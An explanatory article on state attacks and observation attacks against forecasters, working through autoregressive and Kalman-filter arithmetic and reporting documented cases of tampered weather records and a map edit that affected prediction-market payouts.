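# State attacks and observation attacks on forecasters

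## How a forecaster turns readings into predictions

Forecasting means predicting the later course of a process, such as the weather or the demand for electricity, from measurements of it so far. Grid operators use forecasts to schedule power stations and traders use them to agree prices, so someone often stands to gain from a forecast that is too high or too low. Such an adversary can interfere with the process itself (a state attack) or falsify the measurements without changing the process (an observation attack). The effect of either attack depends on how the forecaster handles genuine measurements, and the arithmetic for that is simple enough to follow by hand.

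### From the river to the record

A forecaster, which may be a person, a formula or a neural network, might predict a river's water temperature, measured in degrees above or below the seasonal average. On Monday the water is 2.3 degrees above average. This is the state, written x, and nobody sees it directly. A thermometer shows 3.0. This is the reading, written y, and the extra 0.7 is noise. The forecaster combines the reading with what it has kept from earlier days and predicts 1.6 for Tuesday. On Tuesday the water is 1.9 degrees above average, and the thermometer shows 1.5.

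Tuesday's reading of 1.5 also serves as the outcome record, the figure used to score the forecast or settle a contract. The forecast error is the true outcome minus the forecast, 1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3. The recorded error is the outcome record minus the forecast, 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1. So the river was warmer than predicted but cooler than predicted according to the record, even though nobody cheated. In this example, one thermometer supplies both the forecaster's input and the outcome record, but in other cases they may come from different instruments or organisations.

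To get from 3.0 to 1.6, the forecaster needs a model of how the river changes from day to day and a rule for how much weight to give the thermometer.

### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive (AR) model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values. A model of order d uses the last d of them:

x(t) = θ₁x(t−1) + θ₂x(t−2) + … + θ_d x(t−d) + w(t)

The θs are fixed weights. The last term, w, is a random push that the past does not reveal, and since it averages zero the forecaster leaves it out. (If the series does not average zero, the model also needs a constant.)

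The formula predicts only one step ahead. To predict further, the forecaster can use its own predictions as if they were data, which is called recursive forecasting. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) works through a small example of order 2 with weights 0.5 and −0.6. Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, so the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. Thursday's forecast uses this 0.4 in place of Wednesday's actual value, giving 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1. Friday's forecast uses only the two earlier forecasts, giving 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74.

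All three forecasts follow from the two numbers 1 and 2 and are linear in them. Raising Tuesday's value by one unit moves each forecast by a fixed amount, whatever Monday's value was. The forecaster stacks the recent values in a column, and multiplying by one fixed matrix moves the column forward a day. Doing this h times gives the forecast h days ahead. With order 1 and a single weight φ, the matrix is just φ, so the h-step forecast is φʰ times the latest value.

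*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) lists recursion alongside two other ways to forecast several steps ahead: the direct strategy, which trains a separate model for each distance, and the multi-step strategy, in which one model outputs the whole stretch at once. The usual complaint about recursion is that errors accumulate. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) traces this in the order-1 case, where a small mistake in φ enters the forecast again at every step, and describes the result as exponential divergence. That is too strong for a stable process, because the forecast grows without limit only if the weight is above 1. If the starting value is 1, the true weight is 0.8 and the forecaster uses 0.85, the gap between the two forecasts grows from 0.05 at one step to about 0.12 at five, then shrinks as both forecasts approach zero.

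Recursion does well when the model has the right form. In noisy simulations by Wolff and colleagues, it had a lower total error than their new method on a linear autoregressive process, but a higher one on two nonlinear processes. Some much newer systems also use recursion. Time-series foundation models are large networks that developers train on many series and then apply to new ones. A speed comparison in *FlexCast* (2026) includes three of them (Sundial, TimeMoE and Chronos) that still build a long forecast by calling the model repeatedly. *FlexCast* produces the whole forecast in one call.

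### Noisy readings and the Kalman filter

The AR forecaster above takes its recent values as known. A river forecaster has only the thermometer. The following pair of equations describes its situation, and will serve as a running example:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t), where w has variance 0.68

y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v has variance 1

The first line describes the process. Each day the river keeps 80 percent of its departure from the average and receives a random push, typically of about 0.8 degrees. Over a long period the state has variance 0.68 / (1 − 0.64) = 1.89, so a typical departure from average is 1.4 degrees. The second line describes the instrument, whose typical error of 1 degree is large for a quantity that varies by 1.4. The pushes and the errors average zero, follow a normal distribution, and are independent of each other and from one day to the next.

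Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, published the standard solution. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state and treats each new reading in two moves, which Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, label "predict" and "correct". For the river they are:

prediction = 0.8 × previous estimate

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

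The bracket in the second line is the innovation, the part of the reading that the forecaster did not expect. K is the gain, the share of the innovation that goes into the estimate. The estimate equals the prediction when K = 0 and the reading when K = 1.

The best K depends on which is less reliable, the prediction or the thermometer. Write P for the variance of the prediction's error and R for the variance of the reading's noise. The new estimate is a blend, (1 − K) parts prediction and K parts reading, and the two errors are independent, so the variance of its error is (1 − K)²P + K²R. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

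K = P / (P + R)

and substituting this back leaves an error variance of PR / (P + R), smaller than either P or R.

P is still unknown, because today's prediction depends on yesterday's estimate. Moving an estimate forward one day multiplies its error variance by 0.8² = 0.64, and the new random push adds 0.68. With R = 1, the next day's P is therefore 0.64 × P / (P + 1) + 0.68. In the steady state P no longer changes from day to day, so

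P = 0.64 P / (P + 1) + 0.68

which rearranges to P² − 0.32P − 0.68 = 0. The roots are 1 and −0.68, and a variance cannot be negative. So P = 1, and K = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The filter gets there quickly. A forecaster that starts out knowing only the river's long-run behaviour has P = 1.89 and a gain of 0.65 at the first reading, 0.52 at the second and 0.504 at the third.

This calculation used no actual temperatures. Lall notes in *The Kalman filter*, a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, that the forecaster can compute the error variances before any readings arrive. The gain follows from those variances, so it depends on the noise levels the forecaster assumes and not on how odd a particular reading looks. Unless somebody adds a separate check, a surprise of ten degrees gets the same weight of one half as a surprise of a tenth of a degree.

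Now the 1.6 can be explained. Suppose the filter's estimate for Sunday was 1.25.

- The prediction for Monday is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0.
- The thermometer shows 3.0, so the innovation is 2.0. Innovations in this system have variance P + R = 2, or a typical size of 1.4, and a 2.0 is nothing remarkable.
- The new estimate is 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0. The true state was 2.3.
- The forecast for Tuesday is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6.

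For later days the forecaster keeps multiplying by 0.8, as in any recursive forecast, which gives 1.28 for Wednesday and 1.02 for Thursday. The error variance rises from 1 to 1.32 and then 1.52, and levels off at 1.89. At that point Monday's reading no longer helps, and the forecast is just the seasonal average.

When the two moves are combined, each one-day forecast equals 0.4 times the previous forecast plus 0.4 times the latest reading. Control engineers often call the second 0.4, which is 0.8 × K, the gain, and Lall's slides write it as L. If we replace each previous forecast with its own formula, the forecast becomes 0.4 times today's reading, plus 0.16 times yesterday's, plus 0.064 times the one before, and so on. The steady filter is therefore an autoregressive forecaster working on readings, with an endless list of shrinking weights.

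Conversely, an AR process of any order fits the same pair of equations if x and K are columns, with x holding recent values. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses this form to prove that a simplified version of the neural forecaster Spacetime can match the steady Kalman predictor arbitrarily closely when the data come from a stable linear process of this kind. Some of what holds for the river example therefore also holds for neural networks, though a trained network may not have learned to match the Kalman predictor.

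### Full trust in the readings

A forecaster that treats its readings as exact assumes R = 0. The formula then gives K = P / P = 1, whatever P is. The plain AR forecaster does this when it is given the true weight of 0.8 and uses the latest reading in place of the state. The table compares it with the filter on Monday's figures.

| | Kalman filter, K = 0.5 | Full trust, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the reading of 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
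| Forecast for Tuesday | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weights on the last three readings, newest first | 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Variance of the one-day forecast error | 1 | 1.32 |

The 1.32 is the variance of the random push, 0.68, plus 0.64 times the variance of the thermometer's noise. It equals the filter's error variance two days ahead, so a forecaster that fully trusts this thermometer predicts one day ahead only as accurately as the filter predicts two days ahead, even when no reading has been tampered with. With a perfect thermometer, full trust would not reduce accuracy.

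Many real forecasters fall somewhere between the columns by accident. For example, someone who knows nothing about filters and fits an order-1 AR model to a long record of these noisy readings will find a weight of about 0.52 instead of the process's 0.8, because noise weakens the correlation between one day's reading and the next. That model's error variance is 1.10, close to the best possible.

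### What the adversary knows, and what the adversary can touch

A white-box attacker knows the forecaster's model. In the river example, that means knowing the 0.8 and the two noise variances, and therefore the gain. A black-box attacker has to infer the model's behaviour from inputs and outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the terms slightly differently in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data; a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to submit queries; and a gray-box attacker falls in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. In their main analysis, Anand and Pappas likewise let the adversary know the forecaster, the alarm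 system and the clean historical data, so that a defence has to hold against the strongest opponent.

For a simple forecaster, there can be little difference between knowing the model and seeing its forecasts. Alfeld and colleagues note that anyone who sees the three forecasts in their example (0.4, −1 and −0.74), and knows that the order is 2 and that Tuesday's value was 2, can recover the model exactly. Thursday's forecast gives the equation 0.4θ₁ + 2θ₂ = −1, and Friday's gives −θ₁ + 0.4θ₂ = −0.74. The only solution is θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6. Three forecasts are not enough to recover a large neural network.

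A forecaster first learns its weights from past data (training) and then applies them to new data (deployment). In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training, usually by changing the data, so that the weights come out wrong. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, give the example of a buyer who learns an order-2 model from a company's quarterly profits. A false figure for the third quarter enters the training three times, once as the value to predict and twice as an input for predicting later quarters. It then affects every forecast the model makes, even those made from correct figures.

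State attacks and observation attacks, as the terms are used here, are both deployment-time attacks, in which the adversary changes the model's inputs but not its weights. The literature is inconsistent in its terminology. The 2016 paper has "data poisoning" in its title, but its forecaster uses a fixed, known model and the adversary alters only the initial values fed into it. The 2019 paper therefore classifies it as a deployment-time attack.

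If an operator refits the model every night on the latest readings, a false input on Monday is training data by Tuesday, so the attack falls on the border between deployment-time and training-time. Foundation models adapt to a new series by using a long stretch of its history. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model conditions on that history without re-estimating any parameters. The history is therefore input, however long it is, and falsifying it is a deployment-time attack.

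## What counts as a state attack and what as an observation attack

The two equations for the river need only one extra term each to include an adversary. In general form they are:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), w(t) + u(t))

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t) + o(t)

The function f takes the process from one day to the next, and h gives the reading a perfect instrument would show in a given state. For the river, f is 0.8x + w + u and h is x, with w and v as before. The adversary controls u and o. A state attack is a nonzero u, and an observation attack is a nonzero o.

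Suppose a factory upstream releases warm water on Monday night, and on Tuesday the river is one degree warmer than it would have been. This is a state attack with u = 1. An accurate thermometer shows the extra degree, and 0.8 of it remains on Wednesday and 0.64 on Thursday. If somebody instead adds a degree to Tuesday's figure in the data file, that is an observation attack with o = 1. The edit doesn't affect the river or Wednesday's reading, although a Kalman filter will carry part of it forward in its estimate.

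Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, gave the state attack its name, because it changes the underlying states. Their forecaster is an AR model that reads the state exactly, with no instrument noise and no falsification, so the adversary can move its forecasts only by really changing the process. The rule f may be nonlinear, and the forecaster's model of it may be wrong. They treat the choice of u as a problem of optimal control. (In their notation y stands for the forecast, not the reading.)

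Because u adds to w, the adversary pushes the river in the same way as the weather does. A push of one degree is only slightly larger than the typical natural push of 0.8, so it is hard to detect from a single day's figures. Similarly, a small o is hard to distinguish from instrument noise.

The terms u and o also cover attacks that change how the state evolves or replace a reading. If someone replaces the true reading with a different number, o is the difference between the two. If someone builds a weir so that the river keeps 90 percent of its warmth each day instead of 80, then u = 0.1 x(t), which grows and shrinks with the state. An adversary can also use both terms at once, for example by warming the river by a degree and then subtracting 1, 0.8 and 0.64 from the next three readings to hide the warming.

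### Falsified outcome records

The outcome record is a third target. It has an equation of the same form as the reading:

z(t) = g(x(t)) + n(t) + s(t)

Here z is the record, g gives what a perfect record would show, n is the record's unintentional error and s is the falsification. If the adversary changes only the record, after the forecaster has made a forecast, the forecast and the true outcome stay the same. Only the forecast's recorded error changes, along with any payment that depends on it.

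When one thermometer supplies both figures, as in the river example, o and s are the same number. A false reading for Tuesday is then both the record for the forecast made on Monday and an input to the forecast for Wednesday. If the forecaster has its own sensors and an official station supplies the record, an adversary can falsify either one without changing the other. A state attack also changes the record, but the record is still correct because the attack changed the actual outcome.

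### Steering a forecast and making it wrong

Alfeld and colleagues (2016) call an attack attractive if it pulls the forecast towards a target the adversary has chosen, and repulsive if it drives the forecast as far as possible from the original one or from some other reference point. An adversary who just wants the forecast to be wrong may not succeed with a repulsive attack. If the original forecast would have been two degrees too low, an attack that raises it by two degrees makes it exactly right.

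An observation attack doesn't change the true outcome, so each degree the adversary adds to the forecast lowers the forecast error (the true outcome minus the forecast) by one degree. A state attack can change the outcome as well as the forecast. The factory's warm water raises both the forecast for Wednesday and the river's actual temperature that day, so the factory may get the high forecast it wants while the forecaster stays as accurate as before.

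Chen and Zhu consider an adversary who only wants to steer forecasts toward a target. The adversary is penalized for missing the target and for large pushes, regardless of the forecast's accuracy. The adversary can also choose which forecasts matter: every forecast about one final date, each day's forecast for the next day, or all of them.

The natural gas traders in the 2016 paper have a reason to make a forecast wrong. Two traders agree on a price for a date a week ahead, and on that date one pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price, so each gains from forecasting well and from the other forecasting badly. A bettor in a prediction market can have a similar reason. The market's odds are a kind of forecast, and someone who has bet against them at long odds gets the largest payment when the record departs from what most traders expected. The payment is the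 same whether the outcome itself has changed or only the record.

### One formula for both kinds

In 2016, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford used a single formula for both state attacks and observation attacks, so they did not separate the two. The adversary adds a number δ to each of the recent values that the forecaster uses, changing x to x + δ, and the forecaster runs the AR model on the result. Their examples differ in how δ gets into the data.

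| Adversary | How the figures change | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that is "cooking the books" | The firm misreports its past figures | Observation |
| A hacker with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | The computers visit a web site whose traffic someone forecasts in order to place advertisements | Observation, if the forecast is about human visitors |
| A natural gas trader | The trader uses a store of gas to inflate past figures, such as the amount of fuel stored | Either, depending on whether real gas moves |
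| A paper mill | The mill runs heaters to raise its electricity use, or makes less paper to lower it | State |

The first and last rows are the clear cases. A firm that misreports its profits has not earned any more money. The paper mill actually uses the electricity and has to pay for it (or loses revenue when it makes less paper), and the meters record its use correctly.

The botnet is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the forecaster is predicting. Alfeld and colleagues call its visits false, but the web site's server receives every one of them. If an advertiser wants to know how many people will see an advertisement, the extra visits falsify the reading, and the hacker has carried out an observation attack. But if an engineer is forecasting the load on the server, the extra visits count as much as any others, and the hacker has carried out a state attack.

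In the gas example, a trader who reports gas that does not exist is falsifying an observation. A trader who moves real gas into a tank that the official statistics cover also raises the stock figure, but the figure is still accurate. If other traders respond to the larger stock by offering less, the price being forecast changes too.

One formula gives the forecast shift for both kinds of attack because the forecaster only has the numbers. The same δ produces the same forecast whether it comes from a heater or from a false entry in a spreadsheet. The formula doesn't give the forecast error, which also depends on the true outcome.

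An observation attacker also has more freedom than a state attacker. In the 2016 paper, the adversary sees all the recent values before choosing any perturbation δ. This is realistic for a firm that rewrites old accounts, but someone warming a river can't change last week's temperature and must choose each change before seeing what the following days bring. Alfeld and colleagues left this sequential case to future work, noting that such an adversary can do no better than one who sees all the values first. Chen and Zhu studied it three years later.

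A state attacker also has to deal with the after-effects of earlier pushes. In an order-1 process with weight φ, the change in the state on a given day is

δ(t) = φ δ(t−1) + u(t−1)

An adversary who falsifies readings can make a single edit, raising Monday's temperature by one degree and leaving Tuesday's unchanged. To produce the same two readings by changing the river itself, the adversary has to warm it by one degree for Monday and then cool it by 0.8 degrees for Tuesday.

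The 2019 paper on training-time attacks includes a case in which the after-effect is in the opposite direction. A seller can legally make a company's profits look promising by, for example, channel stuffing (pushing more goods onto distributors than they need yet), rescheduling sales, or moving large purchases from one quarter to another. Alfeld and colleagues discuss this as a way to corrupt training data, but it works equally well on the inputs of a trained model.

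Suppose a company earns 10 million a quarter, and the buyer uses a model in which half of any departure from that average continues into the next quarter. The seller brings a sale worth 1 million forward from the fourth quarter to the third. The buyer sees 11 million for the third quarter and forecasts 10.5 million for the fourth, but the company earns 9 million, so the forecast error is −1.5 million. If the seller had falsely reported 11 million for the third quarter instead of moving the sale, the forecast would still have been 10.5 million, but the company would have earned 10 million and the error would have been −0.5 million, a third as large.

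Channel stuffing is a state attack on a forecast of quarterly profit. If the buyer is forecasting profit for the whole year and the sale falls in that year either way, channel stuffing changes only the buyer's estimate of the profit, so it is an observation attack.

### A test for hard cases

The botnet and the early sale suggest that an act is a state attack if it changes the quantity being forecast, and an observation attack if it changes only the forecaster's inputs. The means do not matter, since an adversary can use a physical object to change a reading or a lie to change the quantity itself.

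Warming the air beside an official thermometer is an observation attack. The air around the sensor really is warmer, and the thermometer measures it correctly, but people who forecast a city's high for the day want to know about the air over the city, which a small heat source does not change. If the thermometer also supplies the outcome record, the attack falsifies that record too.

It is better to judge a station's temperature reading by its purpose, which is to report the weather around the station. The reading can be right or wrong about that however a betting contract defines its outcome. One could object that if the contract defines its outcome as the highest temperature recorded at that station, warming the sensor changes the outcome itself, and so does editing the data file. But on that view, no falsified record could count as false. A trader who only cares about the payment may still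 want to forecast the recorded figure, errors included, and for that trader tampering is one more thing that can affect the result.

Suppose a navigation service estimates traffic from the speed of the phones in people's cars, and someone pulls a cart full of phones slowly down an empty street. The service reports a traffic jam and predicts long delays. A car could still drive down the street without delay, so this is an observation attack.

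Drivers who see the false jam will take other streets, however, and those streets may fill up. The false reading has then changed real traffic by way of the forecast. An attack should therefore count as a state attack only if the quantity would still have changed had the forecast stayed the same. If the service had ignored the cart, traffic would have been normal everywhere, so the cart remains an observation attack even if it changes real traffic. Without this condition, wherever people act on forecasts, any successful deception that affects their behaviour would count as a state attack.

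Suppose an analyst is forecasting next week's deposits at a sound bank, and someone publishes a false report that the bank is about to fail. Depositors believe the report and withdraw their money, and the bank runs out of cash. The lie alone is a state attack, because it makes deposits fall even if the analyst never sees the report and the forecast does not change. If the analyst's model also takes in news reports, the lie is an observation attack as well, because it gives the model a false account of the bank's condition. The false report may even make the forecast accurate, because it causes the trouble it leads the model to predict.

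The paper mill example raises another difficulty because a real change may not last. In Chen and Zhu's equation, a push carries forward to later days just as natural noise does. But if the mill runs its heaters on Monday and turns them off at midnight, the extra demand is gone on Tuesday. An AR forecaster can't distinguish this extra load from ordinary demand, so it predicts that part of it will continue. By the test this is still a state attack, since electricity demand really did rise on Monday. Yet the forecast error on Tuesday is the same as if the mill had falsified Monday's meter reading. To describe this properly, the state needs two parts, ordinary demand that persists and extra load that does not. If the forecaster doesn't separate them, an adversary who knows this can cause an error without falsifying anything.

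### Documented cases of false records

In the best-documented cases of tampering with such figures, money depended on the recorded values, and a forecast was involved only indirectly or not at all. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado) describes a fraud against federal crop insurance programmes that pay farmers when less rain than usual falls. Between July 2016 and June 2017, conspirators covered or damaged rain gauges in southeastern Colorado so that the gauges recorded too little rain. Some of the gauges belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the National Weather Service operated them.

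Two farmers pleaded guilty. One received two months in prison and the other six, and the court ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims. They didn't change how much rain fell on the fields, so in the terms used here they falsified the outcome record (s was negative). Any forecaster who used those gauges would also have received false inputs, though nothing in the official account suggests that the farmers cared about forecasts.

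A case in Paris is less certain. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes two sudden rises in temperature recorded at the Charles de Gaulle airport weather station in April 2026, on days when people had bet on the city's daily high through Polymarket, a prediction market. On 6 April the reading jumped by 4 degrees Celsius in the evening. On 15 April it reached 18.8 degrees in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9, then rose to 21.9 in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly. The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month.

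One account turned a $119 bet on 15 April into a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That is about 180 times the stake, so the market price implied a chance of less than one percent. The bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual one. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the rise.

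Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and made a formal complaint. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, quotes the service's statement, which refers to tampering with an automated data processing system. Forum users have guessed that someone used a portable heat source, but nobody has established a method or publicly identified a culprit. The investigation was still open at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

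If someone did warm the sensor, they falsified the record by about three degrees, the gap between the afternoon's 18.8 and the evening's 21.9. This would also have been an observation attack on everyone else who relied on the station, even if the adversary wanted only to win a bet. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was among those who reported the strange data, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use such readings for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway. Polymarket has since moved its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city.

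The third case involved an edit to a map, not tampering with an instrument. The Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine, which Polymarket uses to settle bets. The Polymarket contract *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15* was to pay out if the map showed any part of a certain intersection in red, the colour for Russian control. In November 2025 someone at the institute edited the map to show a Russian advance there. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the contract resolved and the advance then disappeared.

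The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November and that the institute removed it before work began the next morning. The statement does not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market, that winners could make up to 330 times their stake, and that Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town. The institute also took a researcher's name off its website, and an unnamed source said that he had lost his job. There is strong evidence that the false edit took place, but nobody has established the motive for it.

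The edit falsified the record of what was happening in the town, although the contract's wording again raises the objection about records that define their own outcome. Read literally, the contract made the red shading itself the outcome, so the edit produced that outcome. But the map exists to report who holds the ground, and the institute itself treated the edit as a mistake to remove. The contract also made an exception for control that Russia gained through a negotiated settlement, which would have counted whatever the map showed, so the contract too was meant to be about the actual town.

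News coverage often groups these cases with insider trading, which is different. Reynolds (2026), in *Polymarket let users bet on wildfires. Lawmakers warn that could spur arson*, mentions a US soldier whom prosecutors accuse of using classified information to win $400,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president. Trading on private knowledge alone leaves u, o and s all at zero.

### Screened records and outcomes that people can change

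Kalshi, a rival prediction market, began settling its contract on New York's daily high with data from The Weather Company instead of the National Weather Service on 14 August 2026 (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). The two companies announced a wider partnership later that month. The Weather Company collects government observations and readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. According to Claims Journal, it compares each observation with nearby stations and with weather models, and removes physically implausible values before Kalshi uses the data.

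A check like this would probably have flagged the jump in Paris, since no neighbouring station showed it. But it requires traders to trust a private company's processing as well as the instrument. Gil reports that The Weather Company may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts through its links, which gives the company that keeps the record an interest in the market's growth, though not in any particular result.

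Checking the record makes sense for temperature contracts because a trader can't practically warm a whole city. With wildfires, a trader can change the outcome itself. The Office of Senator Merkley (2026) published a letter in which nine Democratic senators warned the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of prediction markets, that bettors "could be tempted to commit arson" to make sure they win. This would be a state attack because the fire would be real and the official figures would be right. Ensuring that the record was accurate would make the arsonist's payout more certain.

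The senators were also concerned about people influencing fires that are already burning. Jeff Merkley, who initiated the letter, told Reynolds that nobody should have an incentive to slow down efforts to put out a fire. Firefighting helps determine how far a fire spreads, so holding it back changes the process just as lighting a new fire does. The concern remains hypothetical. Authorities have blamed arson for the 2025 Los Angeles fires and for recent fires in Washington state, but have not said that betting appeared to be the motive in either case.

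Kalshi told Claims Journal (*Prediction Market Bets on Wildfires Draw Scrutiny From Senators*, 2026) that it prohibits wildfire contracts because they create "perverse incentives". It does allow trading on earthquakes and hurricanes, which people cannot start at will. Polymarket's regulated American arm does not offer wildfire contracts either, but its international site does, and it took more than $1.2 million in trades on the Palisades and Eaton fires of 2025. Polymarket argues that removing the markets would not prevent a tragedy and would make useful information harder to get. That may be true of fires that would have happened anyway, but the senators are worried that the markets could lead someone to start a fire. Gil describes similar fears that traders might try to get a flight cancelled or interfere with a drug trial when there are contracts on the outcome.

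## What each attack does to the forecast and to its error

Suppose a factory warms the river by u degrees shortly before Monday's thermometer reading. The Kalman filter made its prediction for Monday on Sunday, so the prediction stays the same. The reading and the innovation both rise by u. The filter adds a fraction K of the innovation to its prediction, so its estimate rises by only Ku, although the river is u degrees warmer.

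Write a for the fraction of its warmth that the river keeps each day, which is 0.8. On Tuesday the river is au warmer than it would have been, and the forecast for Tuesday is aKu higher. The forecast error therefore changes by

au − aKu = a(1 − K)u

If somebody instead adds o degrees to Monday's figure in the data file, the filter raises its forecast in the same way, by aKo. The river stays as it was, so the error changes by

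0 − aKo = −aKo

A state attack and an observation attack of the same size therefore shift the next forecast equally, but they change its error in opposite directions. The forecast is too low after the state attack, because the filter attributes part of the real warming to instrument noise, and too high after the observation attack. For a forecast h days ahead, aʰ replaces a in both formulas.

Weather centres use the same arithmetic for accidental errors. In *Bias and data assimilation*, Dee writes the error of an estimate as K times the error in the observations plus (1 − K) times the error in the model's prior prediction, with matrices in place of numbers. A state attack causes an error in the prior prediction because the filter did not expect the push, while an observation attack causes an error in the observations by supplying a false figure.

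### Ten degrees in the river or in the file

In the earlier example, the filter expected 1.0 for Monday, read 3.0 and forecast 1.6 for Tuesday, 0.3 below the true 1.9. If the factory warms the river by 10 degrees before Monday's reading, the thermometer shows 13.0, the innovation is 12.0, the estimate is 7.0 and the forecast is 5.6. On Tuesday the river is at 9.9, 8 degrees warmer than it would have been, and the error is 4.3. If somebody types the extra 10 degrees into the file instead, the forecast is again 5.6, but the river is at 1.9 and the error is −3.7.

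In both cases the attack adds its effect (4 or −4) to the 0.3 error the forecast would have had anyway. This holds in any weather because the filter is linear, so the table lists only the effects of the attack. Each forecast is made the day before.

| Forecast for | Change in the river after the push | Forecast shift after the push | Change in error after the push | Forecast shift after the false reading | Change in error after the false reading |
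|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Wednesday | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Thursday | 5.12 | 4.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

After the push, Tuesday's thermometer reads 8 degrees higher, and the filter has already predicted 4 of them. It adds half of the remaining 4 to its estimate, making the estimate 6 degrees higher than it would have been without the push, and the forecast for Wednesday rises by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The forecast shift is larger on the second day than on the first, even though the river is cooling, because the filter has now used two warm readings. After n days the shift is aⁿ[1 − (1 − K)ⁿ]u and the change in error is [a(1 − K)]ⁿu.

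After the false reading, Tuesday's thermometer reading is untampered and is 4 degrees below the shifted forecast. The filter removes half of this difference and the river model shrinks the rest by a fifth, leaving 1.6 degrees in Wednesday's forecast. In both cases, the effect on the error is multiplied each day by a(1 − K), which is 0.4.

Without an attack, the mean squared error of the one-day forecast is 1. Either attack raises it to 1 + 4² = 17 for Tuesday, then 3.6 and 1.4 for the next two days. Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, derived the corresponding increase for ARIMA models, which include autoregressive ones. He found that a single bad reading does rather little harm to the forecast unless it comes shortly before the forecast is made. But a forecaster who estimates the noise level from data that include the bad reading will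 overestimate the noise, and Ledolter found the resulting prediction intervals quite sensitive to one bad value.

### The choice of gain

The errors in the table are equal in size only because K is 0.5. The next table gives the effect on Tuesday's forecast for other values of K and the forecaster's error variance without an attack.

| Gain K | Forecast shift from either attack | Change in error after a real push of 10 | Change in error after a false reading of 10 | Error variance with no attack |
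|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | −1.6 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | −6.4 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 1.32 |

A higher gain reduces the error from a state attack and increases the error from an observation attack by the same amount. With K = 1 and a correct model, the factory can move Tuesday's forecast by 8 degrees without making it less accurate, because the river also moves by 8 degrees. The same forecaster does nothing to reduce the error from a false entry.

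At the other end of the table, a forecaster with K = 0 ignores the thermometer, so false readings can't affect it. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, call this the trivial solution because it also ignores genuine readings. They propose choosing the gain that minimises a weighted sum of two bounds on the error, one for normal operation and one for a sensor attack.

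The trade-off also holds for nonlinear filters. Suppose a reading is 10 degrees above what the forecaster expected, and the forecaster raises its estimate by m degrees, using any rule. The next forecast will be 0.8 × (10 − m) degrees too low if the 10 degrees are real, and 0.8 × m degrees too high if they are false. These two errors always add up to 8 degrees, so a forecaster responding to a single surprise can reduce its error under one attack only by increasing its error under the other.

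Research on accidental errors shows the same conflict. Statisticians call an unusual disturbance to the process an innovation outlier, and an isolated bad reading an additive outlier. (Here "innovation" means the random disturbance w, not the gap between a reading and the filter's prediction.) Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko (2012) say a forecaster has the competing goals of damping bad readings as far as possible and following real changes as fast as possible, and they find the ordinary Kalman filter "too inert" for real changes (*Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers*).

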